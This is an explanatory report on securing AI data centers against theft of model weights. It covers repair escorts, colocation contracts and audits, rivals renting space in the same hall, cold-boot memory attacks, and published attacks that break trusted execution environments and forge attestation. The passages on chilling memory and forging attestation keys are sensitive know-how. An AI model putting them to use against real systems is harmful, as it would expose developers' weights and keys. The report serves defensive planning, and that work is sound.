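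Missing parts are in some ways easier to detect in an AI data center than at a border post. The servers are in constant use, so a missing accelerator would cause an immediate fault, and software can automatically check the serial numbers of installed parts against an inventory. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining cryptographic proof of each component's identity with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that outsiders could verify the state of a site. But a thief who claims that a drive failed can plausibly explain both the fault and the new serial number.

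In a simpler case in Virginia, a Customs employee removed 27 laptops, worth over $67,000, from the building where he worked, all on one day in December 2023 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *Former CBP IT employee pleads guilty to stealing and attempting to sell*). If the building had exit checks, they didn't stop him. The people in both cases apparently wanted to sell hardware, and neither case shows that anyone was after data. But both show that staff can remove data-bearing equipment from government buildings, which presumably have better security than many offices.

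Physical penetration tests, in which an operator hires people to try to get in or carry something out, could provide some evidence of how often these controls fail in practice. NIST once listed such tests as a separate physical-access control and has since merged them into its general control on penetration testing. No operator of a large AI data center appears to have published results from such tests, which is understandable because they would also help intruders. As a result, nobody outside these companies can say whether escorts catch most bad actions or hardly any.

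### Having fewer visits

An operator can also reduce the number of people who need watching, most simply by leaving failed machines in place, switched off, until the whole system is retired. The computing capacity lost depends on the failure rate and on whether a server with one dead accelerator is still useful. The table uses the earlier rough range of 800 to 7,000 accelerator repairs a year at a site with 100,000 accelerators, and assumes that failures are independent.

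| Repairs needed per year | Accelerators dead after 1 year | After 5 years | Servers with a dead accelerator after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (0.8%) | 0.8% | 4% | 6% | 27% |
| 7,000 (7%) | 7% | 30% | 44% | 95% |

If the other seven accelerators can keep working, the loss could be acceptable at the low failure rate. If one failure makes the whole server useless, the high rate would ruin the site within a few years. The failed machines also still hold their data, so this approach only postpones disposal until all the hardware leaves at once, though the operator can at least plan for that.

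Saving up repairs for a monthly visit looks like a better compromise. Failed accelerators would wait half a month on average, so at the high rate about 290 would be out of service at any time. Even if each one put its whole server out of service, the site would lose only about 2% of its capacity. The engineers would replace just as many parts, nearly 600 accelerators in one visit, so escorting would take as many hours. But the operator could choose the crew in advance, schedule the work in daytime and assign escorts who understand it.

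Locked racks would limit visitors to the machines they came to repair. NIST lists lockable cabinets that can hold several servers, and tamper-detection seals. A broken seal shows that someone opened a rack, but only if the seals are inspected and the intruder has no replacement. Neither measure protects a server from a technician allowed to open it, and both slow every legitimate repair a little.

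Robots could do some of the routine work, such as replacing drives that slide out of the front of a server. Accelerator trays are much harder to handle because they have cables and sometimes cooling pipes. The robots would need technicians to maintain them, and anyone who took control of their software could have them remove drives. Using robots would probably still be an improvement if they can't leave the room, since an insider would need another way to get the drives out.

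The most restrictive approach is to design the site around having few people in it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models but do not train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such a site today with proven technology. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most other uses.

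*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation on defending an AI data center against a hostile state, describes similar trade-offs. Its design keeps the number of people on site to a minimum and tightly limits which physical items can enter. In return, it accepts custom equipment, software that does not change, no networking, and intermittent, delayed service. Accepting interruptions makes it easier to keep people out, because engineers do not have to come in urgently when something breaks. A popular chatbot could not operate like that, and neither could a training cluster whose researchers change the code every day, so most AI data centers will still need escorts.

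## What changes when the building belongs to someone else?

Escorts, searches and door logs are easiest to manage when one company owns the building, the servers and the weights. Many AI developers instead rent space or computing power from another company, which then decides who gets a badge. How much control the developer loses depends on what it rents.

### Three arrangements

A developer with its own site chooses the guards, the technicians and the disposal firm, even if many of the workers are employed by contractors. It can change a lock or view camera footage without asking anyone.

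A developer that takes over a whole building may lease only the shell and the power supply, put in its own servers and hire its own technicians. The landlord's staff then have little reason to open a server. Alternatively, the developer rents the servers too, from a cloud company or a firm that rents out GPUs. The provider's technicians repair those machines, and the provider's disposal firm eventually gets the drives. (Anthropic's critics and defenders have argued over what this means for the weights of Claude.)

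In a shared colocation hall, the developer owns its servers and keeps them in a locked cabinet or a cage, which is a fenced-off area with its own door. The landlord runs everything outside that cabinet or cage.

| | Own site | Building and servers rented from a cloud company | Cage in a shared hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the technicians? | Developer | Cloud company | Developer, plus the landlord for remote hands |
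| Who controls the locks? | Developer | Cloud company | Landlord, unless they agree otherwise |
| Who holds the camera footage? | Developer | Cloud company | Landlord, plus the developer if it adds cameras |
| Who sees the visitor list? | Developer | Cloud company | Landlord for the building, developer for its own cage |
| Who bears most of the loss if weights leak? | Developer | Developer, unless the contract provides otherwise | Developer |

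Renting can be at least as secure as owning, because a large cloud company has guarded data centers for years, while a young AI developer may be building its first. But a tenant finds it harder to check what the guards and technicians do. NIST describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared AI data centers. Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights protected, and the operator wants to protect the site from malicious code that a customer might run. To inspect what its customers run, the operator may need access that the model's owner wants to deny it.

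### One landlord's terms

Equinix publishes the contract it offers to US government customers. A large AI developer would probably negotiate different terms, but the contract is a useful guide to a landlord's standard terms. The customer keeps the list of people allowed into its space and is responsible for everything they do. Anyone who accompanies a listed person also counts as authorized, so a careless employee can bring in a stranger and the customer is responsible for what the stranger does. Employees need a specific permission in Equinix's online portal to bring guests, so customers can limit this risk. However, someone who broke into an administrator's portal account might be able to arrange a visit.

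Equinix's contract limits its remote-hands service, Smart Hands, to visual and physical work on hardware, such as unpacking and cabling, with no access to customer data. But Equinix also advertises emergency repairs and moving deliveries from the loading dock to the cage. "No access" evidently means that technicians have no account on the machine, because a technician repairing a server can usually reach its drives. Equinix may use subcontractors for any of this work, though it remains responsible for what they do.

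That responsibility is limited, because for a claim about a Smart Hands job, Equinix owes at most the fee for that job. If it charged $300 to replace a drive and the technician sold the old one to a competitor, the limit would be $300, however much the weights on the drive had cost to train. The contract also excludes liability for lost profits and for losses from lost or corrupted customer data. The confidentiality clause might not help either, because putting equipment that contains information in the building does not count as disclosing the information to Equinix. These limits do not apply where the law forbids them, and police could still pursue the thief.

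The landlord has some reason for the cap. It earns a modest fee and doesn't know what is on the servers, so it can hardly insure their contents at full value. The contract requires Equinix to carry $5 million of professional and cyber insurance.

Equinix promises to report any actual or attempted break-in at a customer's cage or cabinet within 24 hours of discovering it, or as soon as practical. It doesn't monitor the equipment inside. If an authorized technician plugs an unwanted device into a server, the customer has to find it.

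A customer's departure also creates a risk. If the customer doesn't remove its equipment or say what to do with it within ten days of an order ending, Equinix can treat the equipment as abandoned and sell it. The clause doesn't require anyone to erase the drives first. An AI startup that had run out of money could easily miss the ten-day deadline.

By default, Equinix controls the card reader on a cage door and records footage from one camera inside the cage, pointed at the door. That camera shows who came in but may not show what they did at the racks. Customers can order more cameras or, with approval, install their own. They can also add their own card reader, but it cannot open the door independently, and they must give Equinix two cards for it. Equinix staff also connect the reader to the door, so it may offer less protection against them. A customer can instead ask to replace Equinix's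 system entirely and take responsibility for the door, although Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency.

Customers can custom-order a two-person rule, under which the door opens only after two authorized people present their credentials within a set time. The rule controls only entry, so one person could then leave the other alone with the servers. A customer that wanted to prevent this would also need exit readers or someone watching the cameras.

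### What the tenants share

A cage keeps other tenants away from the developer's servers, but the developer still shares much of the building with them. Spare parts and retired drives may wait at the loading dock beside other companies' deliveries, where a thief could take a drive or swap a part without entering the cage. Remote-hands technicians may work for several tenants in one shift, so a rival that is also a tenant could meet and try to bribe a technician who already has a good reason to visit the developer's cage.

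In the meet-me room, tenants' cables connect to telecommunications carriers and to each other. Somebody working there could unplug a connection or attach a device that copies the traffic. Encryption makes the copy nearly useless, provided the developer also encrypts traffic between its own sites. Cables and cooling air often run above the ceiling or under a raised floor, past many cages. If the cage walls stop at the floor tiles, a person may be able to reach or crawl underneath. This is one reason to want the gap-free enclosures in the SL5 draft.

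Attackers can rarely reach data through power and cooling systems, but they can use them to shut servers down. NIST lists malicious power and thermal attacks among the threats to shared AI sites. *Data Center Security* (2026), advice for data-center builders from the law firm WilmerHale, cites attackers who took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026. A similar attack on a data hall would probably bring in repair crews in a hurry, when guards are most likely to skip their checks.

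### What an audit report leaves out

Tenants can't inspect all this themselves, so they usually rely on an auditor. A common audit report, SOC 2, measures a service company against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. SOC 3 is a shorter version without the detailed test results.

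Telehouse's *SOC 2 Report* (2026) is a Type 1 report on a London colocation company. The auditor, BDO, concluded that the controls were suitably designed as of February 28, 2026, but gave no opinion on whether they worked. Telehouse excluded several criteria on software access because it only provides the space. It also excluded the criterion that data be made unrecoverable before equipment stops being protected, because it does not destroy equipment for customers. These exclusions are reasonable for a landlord, but they mean that a building can have a clean audit report even though no auditor has examined what happens to drives after they are retired and removed.

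DC BLOX's *Type 2 SOC 3* (2025) covers a year at a colocation company in the southeastern United States. The auditor agreed that the company's controls were effective, provided that its customers and its outside guard firm, Weiser Security Services, carried out their own controls. The auditor did not examine those controls. Telehouse's auditor made the same assumption about customers. If a customer forgets to take a former employee off the access list, that person may get in even though the landlord followed every rule the auditor checked.

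The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and several NIST publications, and found that the most widely used standards were not designed for sites that train frontier models. Operators either treat such a site as an ordinary data center or improvise. The study recommends building on NIST's controls for high-impact systems and strictly limiting access to stored checkpoints. It considered only sites with a single owner and tenant, which are easier to secure than shared halls.

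### A rival in the next cage

Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company could get close to an American developer's servers by renting space in the same hall. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who has worked on AI for the federal government. They wrote the article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

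By Shah and Feldman's figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Space is scarce, especially in Southeast Asia, where American companies are looking for it and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing heavily. Tenants therefore accept whatever space is available, and landlords rarely publicize who their other tenants are. Chinese tenants have to obey China's intelligence laws, and short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance. Shah and Feldman conclude that a tenant or technician with regular access could plant surveillance equipment nearby or substitute an altered part, most easily in countries with weaker oversight.

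Neither percentage shows where the most valuable weights are. Shah and Feldman imagine a company training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant, but few ordinary halls have enough power for that. DC BLOX offers cabinets with 2 to 8 kW, and up to 32 kW in one high-density hall. A DGX B300 server draws about 14 kW, so a normal cabinet could not run one and a high-density cabinet could run two at most. A cluster of 16,384 accelerators, the size Meta used for Llama 3, would fill about 1,000 of the high-density cabinets. Other landlords offer denser space, but a customer that large would normally get a hall or a building to itself.

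Running a finished model takes much less room than training one. The 1 TB model in the earlier example fits on one server with eight accelerators, so a single high-density cabinet could hold a complete copy of the weights. Developers also have reasons to put these servers near their users, possibly in rented halls overseas. The argument is therefore much stronger for running models than for training them.

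Shah and Feldman also think a tenant could easily get past card readers, cameras and logs, but they don't cite a case. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned site near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024. That site was a cryptocurrency mine, and the officials were worried about the base rather than other tenants. Renting space gets a spy into the building and its aisles, but not into the developer's cage. A bribed technician could open the cage, but a spy can bribe a technician without renting anything, so the main advantages of being a tenant are probably learning the layout and meeting the staff.

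Well-documented cases of staff taking part in thefts at colocation sites are hard to find. Such thefts may be rare, or the companies involved may keep them quiet. The Chicago robbery on RAND's list was an armed break-in, so it is not evidence about tenants or corrupt technicians.

Operators also have good reasons for some of their secrecy. XMission's *Data Center Policies Procedures*, the rules of a small operator, forbids visitors to approach or inspect other customers' equipment or to disclose customers' names. EdgeCore's *Rules and Regulations* also lists customer confidentiality among its aims. Such secrecy puts an AI developer at a disadvantage by hiding who its neighbors are, but it also makes the developer's own cage harder for a spy to find. Equinix also says that its guards undergo criminal background checks and that it periodically tests its sites with unannounced intrusion attempts.

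Shah and Feldman want developers to find out who else rents space in the building. That would help against a company renting under its own name, but an intelligence service could use a front company, as the planners of Stuxnet reportedly did. The landlord could instead promise in the contract to screen its tenants without naming them. WilmerHale recommends screening tenants and assigning security duties by contract, and a developer renting a cage could ask for both.

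### Government rules

The US government briefly had a rule on where companies could store model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the framework created an export-control category for model weights and revised the system for authorizing data centers. According to Shah and Feldman, the required safeguards included keeping weights on separate servers from other companies' data. This would have kept other tenants' data off the servers holding the weights, but would not necessarily have kept those tenants out of the same data hall.

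BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the data-center security requirements. In May 2025, before either period had ended, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Shah and Feldman wrote in September 2026 that the rule was effectively dead, as was a 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers verify their customers. They added that the Trump administration had shelved a draft restriction on Chinese equipment in US data centers in early 2026.

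Other federal rules still apply. WilmerHale lists reviews of foreign investment, Justice Department limits on foreign access to certain data, and export controls on chips. These rules affect who may invest in a site or use what is inside, but they don't set standards for physical security, such as guards and cages.

NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centers also lacks those standards. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. For a workshop that month, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a framework for an AI data-center security standard and on a RAND standard for SL3, plus a session that included physical and personnel security. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centers. Designating AI as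 critical infrastructure would give the industry access to federal services and tools.

Some European rules are more specific. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits developers that sign it to restricting physical access to systems holding unreleased weights and inspecting those sites for unauthorized people and devices. Because the commitment falls on the developer, one that rents a cage needs a contract that lets it carry out the inspections. The EU's NIS2 directive also sets general cybersecurity duties for data-center companies, and Britain has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since 2024, but neither measure is specific to AI.

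## Can data be read from memory after the power is cut?

A technician normally switches a server off before working inside it. The memory can then take from a fraction of a second to a few minutes to go blank. Researchers have used this delay to recover encryption keys and, in one study, small neural networks.

### Why memory fades slowly

Main memory and HBM are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as the presence or absence of charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the server has to refresh every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. That interval is set for the leakiest of billions of cells, and most cells hold their charge far longer. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (Hassan, 2023) reports that 24 chips showed no errors until they had gone one second without a refresh.

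When the power goes off, refreshing stops and the memory cells gradually lose their charge. The temporary persistence of data in the cells is called remanence. Cold prolongs it because fewer electrons have enough energy to leak through the transistor that holds the charge in.

A cold-boot attack exploits this delay. The attacker either restarts the machine into a small program that copies whatever is left in memory, or moves the memory modules to another machine and reads them there. The decay stops as soon as either machine starts refreshing the memory again.

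### The 2008 experiments

In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) tested six PCs made between 1999 and 2007. They filled part of the memory with a random-looking pattern, cut the power, and counted how many bits had changed when it came back. An error rate of 50% means total loss, since guessing would do as well. At normal operating temperatures, the memory took from about 2.5 seconds to 35 seconds to lose everything, depending on the machine.

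They then cooled the memory of four machines to about −50 °C with an off-the-shelf spray. After a minute without power, about 99.9% of the bits were still correct. One module spent an hour in liquid nitrogen and lost 0.17% of its bits.

A key with even one wrong bit is useless, so someone trying to steal it has to correct every error. If a tenth of the 1s in a 256-bit key have faded to 0s, about 12 bits are wrong, and there are more than 2^56 (72 quadrillion) possible keys to try. But encryption software usually saves time by calculating a longer table from the key and keeping it in memory. With AES, the most common cipher, a 128-bit key becomes a table of 1,408 bits. Every part of the table depends on the key, so a program can look for the key whose table best fits the damaged copy. In DES, an older cipher, each bit of the key appears in about 14 places in the table, so a program can recover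 the bit by taking the value found in most of them.

With this method, Halderman and colleagues rebuilt AES keys with 15% decay in a fraction of a second, and about half of those with 30% decay within 30 seconds. They opened disks encrypted with several popular products, including Microsoft's BitLocker. The automated BitLocker attack took about 25 minutes on a laptop with 2 GB of memory.

BitLocker's default mode, which relied on a TPM alone, left a laptop vulnerable even if it had been off for a long time. The laptop loaded the disk keys into memory at start-up, before anybody logged in, so a thief could switch it on and then attack it. An AI server that unlocks its own drives at start-up could have the same weakness.

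### Newer memory

The PCs in those experiments used types of memory that current servers no longer contain, and the newer modules among them tended to lose their data sooner. Processors also began to scramble data on its way to memory by combining it with pseudorandom numbers. Engineers introduced scrambling to reduce electrical noise, but Intel later said it also protected the contents.

Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, defeated the memory scrambling in Intel's 2015 Skylake processors. Skylake used 4,096 different patterns per memory channel, up from 16 in earlier processors. But memory contains many blocks of zeros, and a scrambled block of zeros is identical to the pattern that scrambled it. The researchers could therefore collect the patterns from the stolen data, and they recovered disk-encryption keys. Searching 8 GB took about 21 hours on an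 eight-core machine.

They also measured seven DDR3 and DDR4 modules, the two generations then in use. At normal temperatures, the modules lost a significant fraction of their data within three seconds. At about −25 °C, they kept 90% to 99% of their data during a transfer of about five seconds.

The firmware company 3mdeb has since tested twelve PC modules of DDR4 and its successor DDR5, the type in many current servers, at about 18 °C (*Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2*, 2025). The three DDR5 desktop modules went blank immediately, and the three DDR5 laptop modules within about four seconds. Most of the DDR4 modules were nearly as quick, but one 4 GB module had only 6% of its bits wrong after 20 seconds and took two minutes to fade completely. An 8 GB module from the same product line lost its data almost at once, so an operator can't reliably predict the delay from the type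 or brand of memory. 3mdeb ran each test only once, and it didn't cool the modules, so the results don't show how long chilled DDR5 would hold data.

An attacker can also make data last longer without cooling the memory. In *Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) connected DDR4 laptop modules to an external power supply while moving them at room temperature. Between 12% and 76% of the data survived, depending on the module. The researchers raised the best result to 94% by first storing data in a pattern that suited the module, but a thief couldn't choose how someone else's weights were stored.

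### A stolen neural network

A neural network may be easier to recover than an encryption key, because a few wrong weights hardly matter. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a Raspberry Pi with Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator, plugged into it. A developer can encrypt the model's files, but the Pi has to decrypt them before sending the model to the stick. The researchers chilled the Pi's memory, restarted the Pi into their own software and copied out the decrypted model, but they didn't read the accelerator's own memory.

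The attack recovered the network's architecture every time, and its weights with an error rate of 0.04%. Across six small image classifiers, accuracy fell by at most 0.5% of its original value, so a model that was right 80% of the time would still be right at least 79.6% of the time. The attack cost less than $10.

Recovery fell sharply at warmer temperatures, though, from 99.96% at −30 °C to 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. Won and colleagues also tested the higher error rates reported in earlier cold-boot work, with 1% of the 1s turning into 0s. Accuracy then fell by as much as 70%, which would take the model with 80% accuracy down to 24%. Training the recovered models to imitate the original's answers brought most of the losses below 10%. Someone who stole a damaged copy of a commercial chatbot could perhaps repair it the same way, by paying to use the chatbot and training the copy on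 its answers.

Won and colleagues left larger networks to future work. Large models often store each weight in one byte, while these classifiers used four, and most of the bits in a four-byte weight barely affect its value. The same error rate might therefore damage a large model more.

### Main memory and HBM in an AI server

Main memory is the easier target in an AI server because its modules can be removed by hand. Stealing a whole model this way would still be difficult. If the server had 2 TB of main memory in 32 modules, the 1 TB model from the earlier example would fill at least 16 of them. It would more likely be spread over all 32, since servers usually distribute data across modules for speed. The thief would have to chill and move them all before the data faded, then read them in a second server, because server modules generally don't work in ordinary PCs. The weights may also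 be in main memory only briefly.

Encryption keys are a more realistic target. An expanded AES key takes up at most 240 bytes and normally stays in memory for as long as the encrypted drive is in use. A thief with both the key and the drive could read everything on the drive. This applies to drives that the server encrypts in software, which may include the boot drives. With a self-encrypting drive, only the password might pass through main memory.

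No published work appears to have recovered data from HBM after a power cut. HBM is a type of DRAM, so its data presumably fades gradually too, but nobody seems to have published how long the data would stay usable. The closest research concerns other kinds of error. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023), for instance, tested an older generation of HBM for a flaw in which repeatedly accessing one row of cells corrupts data in neighboring rows.

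HBM is also much harder to reach. The stacks share a sealed package with the processor, under a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate, so a thief couldn't easily chill them while the accelerator was running. Soldering alone doesn't protect memory. *Ice Ice Baby* (Cui, 2023) describes a low-cost robot that extracts data from memory chips soldered to the circuit boards of small devices. But those chips are separate parts with connections on the board, while HBM's data connections to the processor are inside the package. A laboratory might eventually find a way to read HBM without reaching those connections. *Chypothermia* (2026) proposes measuring extremely cold chips from outside to read the data they retain, without running any code on them.

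A simpler approach would be to leave the accelerator in place and use software to search its memory for leftover data. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, recovered data that programs such as Google Chrome and Adobe Reader had left in GPU memory after closing. This is a good reason for operators to clear HBM before a repair instead of assuming that it is empty once a job ends. It isn't evidence that data in HBM survives a restart today, because the power stayed on throughout and the work is ten years old.

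### Defenses and their gaps

| Defense | Against a restart into other software | Against moving the modules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing memory at start-up | Strong, if nobody can bypass it | None | The thief's machine may not clear memory |
| Full memory encryption | Strong, if the key changes at each restart | Strong | Attacks while the server runs |
| Locked boot settings | Partial | None | A swapped boot drive or reset settings |
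| Two-minute wait with the power off | Strong for uncooled memory | Strong for uncooled memory | Chilled or externally powered modules |

Many servers already clear their memory at start-up because they use error-correcting (ECC) memory, which would report false errors if the server read it before writing to it. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) explains that the firmware does this by overwriting all of the memory, which prevented 3mdeb from getting usable measurements on an ECC machine. Halderman and colleagues warned that a thief could still move ECC modules to a machine that skips this step, and that error correction might help repair the stolen data.

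Memory that erased itself would solve that problem. *CODIC* (2021) proposes chips that destroy their contents whenever they power on, in any machine. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) shows that existing chips can copy one row of data over many others at once, which could make erasure much faster. Both are research proposals, so an operator shouldn't assume its servers have either feature.

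Full memory encryption is the best of the four defenses because a moved module contains only encrypted data, and the processor loses the key when the power goes off. Unlike the old scrambling, it uses a proper cipher. Yitbarek and colleagues calculated that a fast cipher could finish while the processor was waiting for memory, so encryption need not slow the machine down. The feature has since reached ordinary PCs, and 3mdeb had to disable Intel's version to test desktop DDR5. Operators should check that it is switched on and that it covers the accelerators as well as main memory. It doesn't rule out attacks on a running server, such as the one in AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

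Locked boot settings prevent a visitor from simply starting the server from a USB stick. But Halderman and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace the main drive or, on many machines, reset the settings.

The easiest defense is to wait after cutting the power. 3mdeb recommends two minutes, based on the module that took longest to lose its data, and found no practical difference between an orderly shutdown and a sudden power cut. The machine has to be fully off, because memory continues to refresh in sleep mode. Waiting doesn't clear non-volatile memory modules, which fit in ordinary memory slots but are designed to keep their data without power. Operators should check the parts list for these modules and treat them like drives.

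A sensible routine before a repair would be to stop the job, clear the accelerators' memory, restart the server so that the firmware overwrites main memory, and then switch it off. The developer's staff would then watch the server for two minutes before letting the engineer near it, which adds little to a repair that may take an hour. If the server has crashed and won't restart, this wait is the main protection for any unencrypted memory.

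### Could a technician do this while someone watched?

A cold-boot attack would be very hard to hide from an escort. The technician would have to open a running server, chill the memory with a spray can, pull out the modules within seconds of cutting the power, and put them into another machine set up to read them. Even a security guard with no technical training would probably ask what the spray was for. The server would also drop off the network, which should alert the operator if no repair was scheduled.

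Restarting the server into other software is less conspicuous, but firmware that clears the memory would defeat it. Removing an unlocked drive would also be quicker and yield more, so the attack makes sense mainly when the drives are encrypted and the thief has no other way to get the key. Segerdahl, who worked on a later cold-boot attack against laptops, called it "not exactly easy to do" in a statement reported by TechTarget. But he thought that attackers pursuing a bank or large company would know how to use it.

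A repair depot may be a better place to try reading memory after a power cut. The server's original memory contents will have faded long before it arrives, but a complete server that can unlock its own drives will load the encryption keys into memory again when someone switches it on. Depot staff could then cut the power and try to read the keys in private, as many times as they liked. Storing the keys on a separate key server would prevent this, as would removing the drives before sending the server to the depot.

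## Does memory encryption stop someone who can open the server?

Memory encryption defeats cold-boot attacks but is less effective against a technician who attaches a device to the memory of a running server. Chip makers sell a stronger protection, the trusted execution environment (TEE), meant to keep data private even from the company operating the machine. In 2025, researchers broke Intel's and AMD's TEEs with equipment costing about $1,000 or less.

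### What a TEE promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program, or a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one), from the other software on the server. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. An administrator with full control of the server should see only encrypted data. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, and its TDX protects virtual machines. AMD's version is SEV-SNP.

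Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. For example, a cloud company can run the chip while Intel secures it and the customer controls the data.

The customer also needs to know that the TEE is real, since a dishonest operator could run the program on an ordinary server and claim otherwise. Attestation is meant to prevent this. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a report of the result with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The chip maker certifies that key, so the customer can check remotely that the report came from a genuine processor running the expected software.

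Suppose an AI developer keeps encrypted weights in a cloud company's storage. When a server starts, its processor and accelerators produce signed reports, and a verification service compares them with known-good values. According to NVIDIA, secrets such as the model's decryption key can be sent to the virtual machine once it passes this check. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the virtual machine then encrypts data and puts them in a shared buffer, and the accelerator copies them into its own memory and decrypts them there.

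Unlike a separate key server, a TEE is supposed to protect the weights in a running machine, which matters most to a developer that rents its servers and can't choose the administrators. Several developers, including Anthropic, have worked on running models in TEEs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected system, and the newest version of NVIDIA's technology covers a whole rack of 72 accelerators.

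### Why repeated ciphertext is a weakness

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. The encryption depends on the memory address, so the same data produce different ciphertext at different addresses. But if a program writes the same data twice to the same address, the ciphertext is the same both times. Someone watching the memory bus, which connects the processor to the memory modules, can see these repeats.

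In a toy example, a program checks a four-digit code, 7371, by copying each digit in turn to the same address. The letters in the table stand for the ciphertexts on the bus.

| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | Fourth digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Deterministic encryption | K | R | K | B |
| Encryption that changes with every write | T | D | W | H |

With deterministic encryption, an observer learns that the first and third digits match and that the others differ, which reduces the possible codes from 10,000 to 720. If the observer can also get the program to process the digits 0 to 9 in a known order, they can list the ciphertext for each digit and then read off the secret code without ever learning the encryption key. If the ciphertext changed with every write, the list would be useless.

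Real memory encryption works on 16-byte blocks, which have 2^128 possible values, far too many to list. So the method works only where a program chooses between a few values, as programs that sign messages often do. They process the secret signing key a few bits at a time, fetching one entry from a small table each time. If a program takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit key.

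Model weights are a poor target for such a list because a block of 16 one-byte weights could have almost any value. They may still leak in other ways. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights from patterns in ciphertext. But an attacker who can steal the attestation key can more easily trick the developer into handing over the model's decryption key.

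### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three 2025 attacks use a memory interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) showed in 2020, also with an interposer, that the addresses on the bus were not encrypted, so an observer could learn which parts of memory a protected program was using. That setup cost around $170,000, which made such attacks easy to dismiss as laboratory work.

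| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | Also needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Control of software on the server | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | About $50 | Control of software on the server | An SGX key used for attestation, forged AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | A modified operating-system kernel | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

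WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer that reads signals without altering them and a logic analyzer, which records electrical signals, to capture the ciphertext. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware and see the data of anyone who trusted it.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer on the memory bus to change some of the addresses that the processor sends, so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then reach protected memory through an address that the processor treats as harmless. An earlier attack by the same team, BadRAM, created such duplicates before the server started, and Intel and AMD responded by checking for them at start-up. According to cysecstream (2026),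 Battering RAM gets past those checks because it leaves the addresses unchanged at start-up and alters them once the server is running.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in most new servers, using second-hand parts and an outdated logic analyzer. Their setup could monitor only one memory channel, while the Intel servers they tested require at least 16, so they modified the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. They could do this because a TEE isn't supposed to depend on a trustworthy operating system.

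They then stole the key that Intel uses to certify a machine's attestations. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's system still classed it as trusted. With that key, they could sign a false report for any program, even one running elsewhere without protection. AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the operating system, but not from a device on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on those processors too.

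Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's protection without attacking an accelerator. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel one, and so ran a chatbot interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation outside any TEE. If an AI developer's system released the model's key after these checks, it would have sent the key to an unprotected machine. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weights, but a TEE is supposed to make it safe to leave those in someone else's storage.

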